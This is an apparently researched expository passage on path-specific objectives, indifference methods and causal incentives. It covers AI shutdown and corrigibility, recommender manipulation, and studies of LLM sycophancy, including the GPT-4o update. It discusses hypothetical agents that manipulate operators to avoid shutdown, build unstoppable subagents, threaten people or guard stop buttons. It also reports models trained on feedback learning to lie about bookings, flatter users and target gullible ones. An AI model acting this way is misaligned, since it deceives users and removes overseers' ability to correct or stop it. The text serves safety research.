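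### Stability and the puzzle box

The claim that a path-specific agent is safe therefore requires an assumption about the world as well as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. Path-specific objectives suit states that are similarly easy to harm deliberately but hard to harm by accident.

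"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" also relates stability to the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes its user type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project protects against accidents but not against an attacker, who can type the same words. Asking for a secret password would protect against both. A path-specific objective stops the agent from acting like an attacker, so the remaining danger is accidents.

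Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one ordinary behaviour that leads to harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political opinions. The first case seems stronger, because a robot that stacks boxes is unlikely to rewrite its reward program by accident. People hear political arguments from many sides, but a recommender may show one person dozens of posts a day that all push in the same direction. In the recommender experiment, even a random feed changed users' interests.

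The puzzle box also makes the problem look easier than it is, because an agent that optimizes something else does not act at random. Someone who enjoys pressing panels that slide will soon open the box, even with no interest in what is inside. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting post, given her current worldview, would also radicalize her. A path-specific recommender shows her that post because it interests her now. They call such effects incentivized side effects and describe studying them as an important task for future work.

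Small side effects can add up if the system takes a fresh reading of the user's opinions each day. Suppose opinions run from 0 (moderate) to 10 (extreme), and a user is most likely to click on a post one point more extreme than her own view. Reading a post moves her halfway towards it. On the first day the system shows her a post at 1, and she moves to 0.5. The next day it reads her view as 0.5 and shows her a post at 1.5, which moves her to 1. After 20 days she reaches 10, although moving her never improved the outcome the system calculated. If the system had kept her original view of 0 as the default, it would have kept showing her posts at 1, and her view would never have passed 1. In this case, a default that never updates limits the damage, but the posts suit her less well.

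### Impact incentives

The instrumental control incentive doesn't capture such effects because it covers only changes that raise the agent's score. Carey defines a broader notion, the impact incentive, which includes predictable side effects. It compares the agent with a baseline policy $\pi'$. An impact incentive on a variable $W$ exists if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ far enough from the value it would have had under the baseline:

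$$E\big[\delta(W_{\pi},\, W_{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

Here $\delta$ measures the distance between the two values, and $c$ is a positive threshold. The analyst chooses $\delta$, $c$ and the baseline.

In the forecasting example, let $W$ be 1 if there is a panic and 0 if not, and let the baseline be the cautious forecast. The only optimal policy under the path-specific objective is to publish the bold forecast, which changes $W$ from 0 to 1. The system therefore has an impact incentive on the panic for any threshold below 1. It has no instrumental control incentive, because its score would be 3 with or without the panic. The impact incentive depends on the baseline. If the agency had always published bold forecasts and we took that as the baseline, the incentive would disappear, although the panic would be just as bad.

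The two incentives also have different graphical tests:

| | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | The agent gains by influencing $W$ | Doing well at the objective changes $W$, for whatever reason |
| Graphical test | One path, $D \dashrightarrow W \dashrightarrow U$ | Two paths, $D \dashrightarrow W$ and $D \dashrightarrow U$ |
| Forecasting system and the panic | Absent | Present |

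An impact incentive on $W$ requires a path from the decision to $W$, because otherwise no policy could change $W$. It also requires a path from the decision to a utility node, because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal. Carey proves that these two paths are enough by constructing a model in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and both $W$ and $U$ take that value. The only optimal choice is 1, so $W$ differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

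Cutting the path from opinions to the score removes the instrumental control incentive. The design still admits an impact incentive, because posts still affect opinions and also affect the score by another route. Almost any useful design admits an impact incentive for every variable the agent's action can affect, so the graphical test can rule out side effects only in trivial cases. In other cases, designers have to estimate how large the side effects will be and whether they are harmful.

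*Human Control* gives an example in which a side effect undermines human control. Half the time, an operator wants the agent to shut down, and she requests this unless the agent manipulates her. Manipulating her slightly increases the agent's task reward, by a route unrelated to her instruction. Utility indifference and causal indifference both remove the agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but under either method the agent manipulates her for the extra reward and then follows her instruction. As a result, she sometimes doesn't request a shutdown she wants. Her average utility is −1/4, no better than if the agent had simply shut down.

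Side effects can also be as well adapted to the agent's objective as deliberate influence is. Carey illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano about Q-learning. We could treat the whole learner as an agent that maximizes reward. If its action earns reward by changing the next state of the world, it then has an instrumental control incentive on that state. But we could instead treat only the part that selects actions as the agent, with the learned estimate of each action's value as its utility. The next state is then a side effect, because the estimate is already fixed when the agent acts. The machine behaves identically under both descriptions. If it has learned from past rewards that steering people leads to reward, it will steer them just as effectively under the second description. The absence of an incentive is therefore reassuring only if the objective doesn't contain the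 effects that the designers meant to leave out.

### Planning in a model that the agent may know to be false

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes how to build an agent that ignores selected effects. He separates the "learning world", where the agent acts and collects data, from the "planning world", a model in which it works out what to do. The agent goes through four steps:

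1. It uses its observations to learn how the learning world responds to its actions.
2. It builds a planning world from what it has learned, with some arrows deleted or redirected as its designers specified.
3. It finds the best action in the planning world.
4. It carries out that action in the learning world.

For example, a stop button can work in the learning world but have no effect in the planning world. In its plans, the agent carries on as before even if someone presses the button, so it gains nothing by guarding it. This holds even if the agent has ample evidence that the button works, because the planning world is not meant to be accurate. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance" and reports Armstrong's result that it is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making an agent indifferent by adjusting its reward.

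Holtman argues that even a very intelligent agent would not remove the button to keep it from blocking its goal, and that expecting it to do so confuses the two worlds. The reward function applies only to plans in the planning world, and the agent in the learning world carries out the resulting plan. Better predictions make the planning world more accurate in other respects but don't restore the deleted arrow. This argument is convincing for an agent that really has this structure, but it gives less assurance about a neural network that has only learned to behave as if it did.

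Even in Holtman's design, the agent may have other reasons to interfere with the stop button. He says the design suppresses the incentive, since deleting one path removes the direct incentive but can leave indirect ones along other paths. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in its planning world are modelled on real people, who would take the threat more seriously if they couldn't reach the button. The agent therefore has a reason to block access to the button, even though pressing it does nothing in the planning world. This reason disappears if the agent predicts that overseers will always reach the button first, but if it expects to block access before they reach it, blocking the button and making the threat may be its best option.

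A physical object can also matter to the agent through causal pathways that the designers didn't cut. Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can update its reward function. The agent ignores how the terminal's future signals would affect its reward, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal nearby that is easier to get. The agent then leaves the terminal alone because taking it apart would be more work than using the scrap.

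A false model can also cause problems. In simulations of such an agent, the people in the planning world had no working terminal, so they could not correct the agent peacefully and ended up attacking it. An agent that expects such an attack might prepare to fight in the real world, where people could have used the terminal instead.

### Successors and subagents

When an agent hands part of its work to another system, the cut doesn't automatically carry over. A corrigible agent is one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Nayebi (2026) still starts from these requirements.

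An agent that ignores its own influence on a variable also ignores its subagents' influence on it. Suppose the path-specific recommender can delegate the choice of posts to a subagent. An off-the-shelf subagent that maximizes ordinary clicks would show five panda posts. The recommender evaluates this as if the user's tastes stayed at their original value, so it values the result at 0.66 clicks. A custom-built subagent with the same path-specific objective as the recommender would show cat posts, worth 0.97 clicks. If both subagents cost nothing, the recommender chooses the custom-built one. But if building it costs the equivalent of 0.4 clicks, its value falls to 0.57, and the recommender deploys the off-the-shelf one instead. That subagent then changes the user's tastes to get more clicks, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

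For shutdown, the choice of default matters, because an agent with utility indifference plans only for the case without a request. If a subagent that nobody can stop would earn 5 and a stoppable one would earn 4, it builds the unstoppable one. Causal indifference instead maximizes

$$E[R^N \mid do(\text{no request})] + E[R^S \mid do(\text{request})],$$

where $R^N$ is the normal reward and $R^S$ is a penalty of $-k$ if the agent or any of its subagents is still running after the request. With $k = 100$, the unstoppable subagent scores $5 - 100 = -95$ and the stoppable one scores 4. The agent therefore builds the stoppable one, although it has no incentive to influence whether the request comes.

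This depends on a definition of shutdown that includes subagents, and *Human Control* points out that such a definition becomes difficult to specify when a system has outsourced its work. The recommender's objective has no similar term. It is calculated using the same opinions whichever subagent the recommender deploys, so it never penalizes the recommender for deploying a subagent that changes opinions.

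Small gains or losses can also decide what an indifferent agent does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive form of utility indifference in which the reward for shutting down equals what the system would expect to earn by continuing from that point. Such a system allows people to shut it down if avoiding the button would reduce its expected reward, but it has a reason to reuse the button's parts or computing resources if doing so brings a slight benefit. The paper concludes that this version also fails to make systems preserve their shutdown behaviour in subagents. It suggests basing the reward for shutting down on what the system would earn if it avoided shutdown, so that avoiding the button brings no advantage.

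Holtman became less optimistic about controlling subagents. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he argued that a particular kind of indifferent agent would, under stated conditions, avoid building subagents that nobody could stop. It would also have an incentive to protect the reward function that contains its shutdown behaviour, and therefore to pass that behaviour on to its successors. But in 2021 he described the general problem of stopping every possible subagent in an emergency as unsolved. In his newer design, the stop button does nothing in the planning world, so an agent planning there would treat giving a subagent a working button as wasted effort.

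He adds a mechanism that automatically stops the agent when its expected score, which he uses to measure its power, exceeds a limit. Because the agent's plans include what its subagents would achieve, the mechanism may stop the agent before it finishes building a powerful subagent. If the score exceeds the limit only after the subagent has started running, the mechanism stops the agent but not the subagent.

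### Why indifference may still be the better choice

Defenders of path-specific objectives need only show that indifference is safer than the available alternatives. If designers include the delicate state in the reward and guess wrong about what they want, the agent will search for ways to move the state in the wrong direction, and this search does the most damage when the state is easy to manipulate. An indifferent agent causes harm only when the harm happens to coincide with something else the agent is rewarded for. In a related argument, Nayebi presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value.

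The forecasting example supports this argument if the designers don't know how much harm a panic does. Suppose they had left in the path through the public's reaction and rewarded the system for accuracy as well as usefulness. Panics make gloomy forecasts come true, so the public's reaction would add to the score. The system could also publish a third, alarmist forecast.

| Forecast | Score through the kept path | Extra score from the public's reaction | Real cost of the reaction |
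|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bold | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Alarmist | 1 | 9 | 30 |

The ordinary system scores these forecasts at 2, 7 and 10 and publishes the alarmist one, for a total value of $1 - 30 = -29$. The path-specific system publishes the bold one, for a total value of −7. That is still worse than the cautious forecast, but the system no longer chooses a forecast because that forecast will cause a panic.

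Designers can reduce the remaining harm by adding a separate penalty for panics to the path-specific score. If the penalty is a fraction $\beta$ of the real harm, the bold forecast scores $3 - 10\beta$, which is less than the cautious forecast's 2 whenever $\beta$ is greater than 0.1. The designers could underestimate the harm of a panic almost tenfold and still get the cautious forecast. But like other penalties on change, this one gives the system a reason to control whether panics happen, so the system might prevent them by any available means, including withholding news that people need.

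Carey therefore recommends choosing a method based on the risk designers want to prevent. A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users but leaves them free to discover new interests. If designers also want the recommender to protect users from political extremists who post on the service, they need a penalty, because an indifferent recommender has no incentive to intervene.

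Monitoring can help without giving the agent a new goal. *Human Control* suggests using indifference methods to remove an incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to try to detect lies that occur anyway. It also suggests having AI advisers debate a plan's merits before a person approves it, and adding penalties that favour small or reversible effects.

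Holtman also expects any single mechanism to fail sometimes, so he recommends several independent ones. To protect the agent's computer, for example, he surrounds it with sensors and caps the reward so that the agent can gain at most $B$ by tampering. If the penalty for setting off a sensor is $200B$, even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection has an expected penalty of $0.01 \times 200B = 2B$, which is more than the agent could gain. However, a very large penalty could endanger bystanders, because the agent may build defences around the sensors to keep everyone else away.

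He therefore adds a decoy button that gives more reward than tampering could, inside a separate zone with a lower penalty for entering. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors does best by going to the decoy first. Pressing the button shuts the agent down, but this shutdown doesn't exist in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it before pressing.

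## Separating the human reactions that count from those that do not

Nearly all of a chatbot's useful effects happen through the person who reads its answers, and so does any manipulation. Its designers want the objective to count the path on which the reader understands an answer and acts on it, and to exclude the path on which the answer shifts her values or weakens her judgement.

Suppose an assistant gives advice on household repairs, and its reward is the reader's rating out of ten. A small diagram has two paths:

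$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{answer} \to \text{understanding} \to \text{rating} &\qquad \text{(keep)}\\
\text{answer} \to \text{standards} \to \text{rating} &\qquad \text{(cut)}
\end{aligned}
$$

"Standards" here means how good an answer must be for the reader to rate it highly. Suppose a reader wants to fix a dripping tap. If she gets no answer, she gives a rating of 2. If she gets clear instructions, she fixes the tap and gives a 7. Vague instructions accompanied by praise would get a 5 by her usual standards, but the praise makes her less critical, so she gives a 9.

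| Answer | Score if both paths count | Score if both paths are cut | Score if only understanding counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear instructions | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Vague instructions with praise | 9 | 2 | 5 |

If the diagram shows the reader as a single node, the designers can only choose between the first two columns of scores. If they keep the node, the assistant flatters her, and if they cut it, the assistant has no reason to answer. To get the last column, they have to split the reader into two nodes and predict her rating from a combination of understanding and standards that may never occur together.

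### Two swords

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman published a counterexample in which this kind of split fails. In their example, a mobile game sells weapons, and a system chooses each new player's first opponent. The game can use a trick described in a patent filing and match the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

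The match changes how the player ranks the weapons, and her ranking affects what she buys. To remove the incentive to manipulate the ranking, the designers score each opponent by what the player would buy if she still had her original ranking. This calculation keeps all the other effects of the match, including what she has learned about playing the game.

In one version, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom. The two swords work equally well, and the player knows this at the start. The flashy one has sound effects and lightning, and it costs more, say 20 coins against 5 for the longsword.

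If the player faces an opponent with a longsword, her ranking of the swords doesn't change, and she buys the longsword, which is cheaper. If her opponent has the flashy sword, the match convinces her that it is better, and she spends 20 on it. An ordinary system therefore picks the opponent with the flashy sword. If the calculation uses her original ranking instead, she would buy the longsword after either match, so both opponents score 5 and the system gains nothing by misleading her, though it might still pick the opponent with the flashy sword to break the tie.

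### A sword and a mace

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. It is as effective as the longsword, but players use the two weapons differently. A newcomer who watches a strong opponent starts learning to use that opponent's weapon, so the match now changes her skill as well as her ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill she picks up | Her ranking afterwards | What she buys | Does this occur? |
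|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword, 5 coins | Yes |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | Mace, 20 coins | Yes |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Unknown | Never |

To score the opponent with the mace, the system needs the missing entry in the last row. Its records fit the rule that players buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one if two are tied. This rule predicts 5 coins, and the cut works. But the rule that players buy the weapon they have begun to learn fits the records equally well. It predicts 20 coins whatever ranking the designers put into the calculation, so the system still matches newcomers with the opponent with the mace, as it did before the cut.

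Skill has become a proxy for the ranking. The system found this proxy itself while learning to predict purchases, unlike the hours that angry users spend on a service, which the designers put into the objective.

The two versions of the game differ in their mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For skill $K$ and ranking $R$ it is

$$I(K;R) = \sum_{k,r} P(k,r)\,\log_2 \frac{P(k,r)}{P(k)\,P(r)}.$$

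Suppose half the players meet each opponent. In the game with two swords, everyone learns the same skill, so skill reveals nothing about the ranking and the mutual information is zero. In the game with the mace, each of the two combinations that occur has probability ½, and

$$I(K;R) = 2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

One bit is enough to identify the ranking exactly, so the data can't show which of the two variables drives purchases.

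The cut fails even if the predictor relies only partly on skill. If the predictor gives the skill rule a weight of $w$ and the ranking rule the rest, the opponent with the mace scores $5 + 15w$ and the opponent with the longsword scores 5, so the manipulation returns for any $w$ above zero.

More data may not help much if the missing combination is rare. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose 10 players in 10,000 keep their original ranking after seeing the mace, and nine of them buy it for its looks. Because of those nine purchases, the system now predicts $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 5 = 18.5$ coins and shows everybody the mace.

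They argue generally that a manipulative action usually leaves traces in several variables at once. Traces typical of successful manipulation are also typical of high spending, and resetting one variable may weaken this association without removing it. Armstrong's utility indifference avoids the problem because the event it alters in the calculation is random and in the future, so it shares no information with anything the agent can affect now. A player's opinion of a mace, however, is not independent of the rest of her mind.

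### Two replies

Everitt replied that the absence of a control incentive had never ruled out influencing a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had recently renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought "side effect" understated the danger, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be subtleties there.

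The reply defends the definition well. The graphical theorem still holds, and a system that knew how ranking and skill each affect purchases would give the mace credit only for the skill. The reply does much less to show that the method protects players. The designers adopted the cut to stop the system from choosing the opponent who misleads newcomers, but the system still chooses that opponent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that mutual information can lead to systematic influence without an incentive, which they treat as a threat to stability.

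Holtman objects that Armstrong and Gorman's detailed diagram lets the match affect purchases only through ranking and skill. An opponent might also steal everything the player owns, and she would then have to buy replacements. Holtman adds a direct arrow from the match to purchases to cover such cases, and another from skill to ranking to show why the two change together. The designers can then hold both skill and ranking at their original values. In the example, the mace and the longsword would both score 5 again.

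He points out that the designers could go on separating out variables and holding them constant for a long time. Each one leaves the system less able to raise purchases, and at some point it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. He also asks whether the problem in the example is that the system manipulates players' rankings or that it optimizes for purchases at all. If the problem is optimizing for purchases, the correlation between skill and ranking is irrelevant.

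Redrawing the diagram solves the problem with the mace, but a system that gets no credit for a player's skill has no incentive to find her an opponent she can learn from, which players might want. The fix also depends on somebody having thought of skill. The direct arrow that Holtman leaves in place could hide another proxy, such as how many of the player's friends now carry maces.

### Where to draw the nodes

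Designers can always redraw a path through a node as a single arrow without changing the model's predictions, as Holtman also notes. So a diagram with one node for the reader may be as accurate as one with twenty, but designers can cut different arrows in each. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of nodes among the unsolved problems of their method, because it is often unclear how to divide reality into nodes. Designers also have to observe the nodes they choose, which is difficult when a node represents somebody's beliefs.

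*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, separates a user's beliefs about reality from her value judgements and her actions. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into the view that economic needs should come first, which is not her own value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, so that her action fails to match her values.

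For an assistant that informs people about planning decisions, designers could plausibly cut the arrow from the assistant's answer to the user's value judgements. They couldn't cut the arrow to her beliefs, because truthfully telling her that a forest contains endangered species uses the same arrow as falsely telling her that it is scrubland. Accurate and false beliefs are different values of one variable. To reward only accurate beliefs, someone has to check what is true, so designers again face the task of specifying a good reward.

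Researchers can at least measure some of these nodes separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with human participants that measure changes in belief separately from changes in behaviour, and compare a model's influence with that of static cards. The belief measure also distinguishes strengthening a person's existing leaning from reversing it. Designers would need data like these to estimate how much of a model's score comes through each node.

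### Training on simulated users

Language models can learn to exploit human reactions when their training rewards them for users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the simulated users gave some of the model's answers a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They used 128,000 different openings in four kinds of conversation.

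The last column of the table applies the path-specific approach to their results. Williams and colleagues did not test it.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned | Arrow to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish they already had | To encourage the wish | From agreement to the user's pleasure |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie about failed bookings, or to cast doubt on the trip | From the answer to the user's mistaken beliefs |
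| Advice on a risky act | A good short-term experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers | From the answer to the user's decision |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views | From agreement to the user's pleasure |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy and politics conversations lasted only one turn, so short-sighted training would not have prevented it there. A path-specific objective that protected users' preferences would not have prevented it either. The therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, so the model got a thumbs-up for giving it without having to change what they wanted. Encouragement would score just as well with each user's preferences held at their default.

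Cutting the arrow from agreement to pleasure would help, but the rating would then have to measure something else, such as whether the advice did the user any good. A more precise remedy for the booking conversations is to predict how the user would have rated the answer if she had known that the booking had failed. An honest report of the failure would then keep its score, while a lie would lose its advantage. This is possible because the designers know whether the booking went through, but nobody has a similar record of what a person in therapy ought to want.

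The advice conversations are harder still, because good advice also works by changing what the user decides. Removing that causal path from the objective would leave the model with no incentive to talk anyone out of smoking.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users resistant to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, the model learned to recognise those users and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. In the main version, the model saw a description of the user that included hints of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without these hints. To target users this way, the model needs information about them before it answers. Paid raters reveal less about themselves, so it is harder for a model to exploit their individual weaknesses.

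Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model trained with this filter stopped lying about bookings but learned to get a thumbs-up more subtly, by discouraging users from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

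The same pattern appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But other language models played the users, and the advice conversations relied on the unrealistic assumption that people who did something harmful would be pleased with the result. The experiments show that training finds such paths where they exist, but not how common the paths are among real users.

### The GPT-4o update

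In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this appeared to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

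OpenAI's tests before release didn't include one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. A small trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

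In this case, the arrow to cut is the one from an answer's agreeableness to the user's approval at that moment. OpenAI would have wanted to keep the rest of the thumbs-down signal, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But a single click combines the user's reaction to agreeableness with their reaction to real problems. The company also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Its account is an early assessment by the people responsible and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings as a controlled experiment would.

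### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Such training first fits a reward function $r$ to people's choices between answers, then shifts the model towards answers with high rewards. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a single prompt, the ideal form of this training changes the probability of endorsement by

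$$E_{\pi_\beta}[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\beta$ is the trained one and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Sycophancy grows exactly when endorsing the false belief goes together with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's own answers.

For example, suppose the original model endorses a mistake 20 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for endorsing it and 0 for correcting it. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to 40 per cent, and training with $\beta = 2$ raises it to 65 per cent. If the original model endorsed the mistake only once in 1,000 answers, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise the rate to 0.27 per cent.

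Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward and fell on the others.

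The arrow to cut runs from agreement to the rater's approval. Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac1\beta \log \frac{E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r} \mid g=1]}{E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r} \mid g=0]}\right\}.$$

In the example, $\lambda = 1$, which cancels the reward for agreeing and returns the rate to 20 per cent. The penalty therefore resembles a path-specific objective that takes the original model's behaviour as its default, so it preserves whatever sycophancy that model had. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false, and a model under training could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but haven't tested it by training a model.

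They also suggest separating the person who asks from the person who rates. If a question rests on a mistaken premise, the person who asked it may believe that premise and so prefer answers that repeat it. An independent rater is less likely to believe it. This would weaken the unwanted path itself, without a counterfactual calculation, but it remains a conjecture.

### Agreement as a proxy for being right

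Agreement is often the correct response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separate agreement with sound claims from agreement that should have been withheld for the user's sake. In three datasets of human preferences, they compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where the user was right.

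The researchers point out that such data may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. Where most users are right, the correct answer usually agrees with the user, so a model that learns to value agreement fits the data nearly as well as one that learns to value correctness. A designer who reset only the rater's wish for flattery would leave that proxy in place. More examples in which the correct answer contradicts the user would help, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data in this way before training.

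Preferences also differ between the collections. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, visitors who voted on answers on the Chatbot Arena website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The strength of the unwanted path therefore depends partly on whom the designers ask and how.

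Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or other models. This removes the human reaction from training, but the rules can reintroduce the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with 20 pairs of instructions, one version emphasising a value and the other suppressing it. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasising version in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9 per cent against 36.9 per cent. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

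Their last experiment involved no training. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before her question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This effect follows the arrow from the user's profile into the model's decision, whereas a path-specific objective cuts arrows that lead away from the decision. Designers would instead have to withhold the profile from the model when a question calls for a factual correction, and accept that its answers would be less personal.

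Some sycophancy may not come from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models imitate earlier in training, measuring how closely each matches a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. Preference data matched the pattern more closely only for the model OLMo 3. If a model learned to flatter by copying flattering examples, no reward passed through a reader's reaction, so a path-specific objective would have no such path to remove.

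Evidence from real users suggests that ratings would often reward responses that could distort users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them, most commonly because Claude agreed with what the user already believed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred answers with this potential.

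These correlations don't show that Claude had learned to seek this approval, and people who rate conversations may differ from people who don't. But the correlations do identify three arrows that a developer who wanted to train on the ratings would have to deal with, one for each part of the user that Sharma and colleagues distinguish. Only the arrow to value judgements seems possible to cut cleanly.

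### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Even a perfect model of the reader would not settle which changes in her the system may cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by letting a person's reward function change over time. Her reward function $R_\theta$ depends on her cognitive state $\theta$, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates what happens.

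In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 each time once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. No policy is best for both his original self, who would never want to see such material, and his converted self, who would always want to.

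Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the system instead offered piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, and the ratings were exactly the same, many would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not determine which influence is desirable, since a different story about the same numbers can reverse our judgement.

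They compare eight possible objectives. The one closest to a path-specific objective evaluates each step with the reward functions the person would have had if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi\; E\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. For Bob, this objective rules out both the conspiracy theories and the piano lessons. It gives up any chance of helping people to develop better preferences than they would have reached by themselves.

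A path-specific objective can also fail to protect people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. If an AI system encouraged him, he would become a poet and hate it. The objective scores the system by the preferences Derek would have if left alone, and those preferences favor the encouragement. The system therefore pushes him into a life he comes to dislike and keeps him there, even though changing his preferences does not raise its score.

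Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that doesn't require anyone to say which of a person's selves is right. A policy passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

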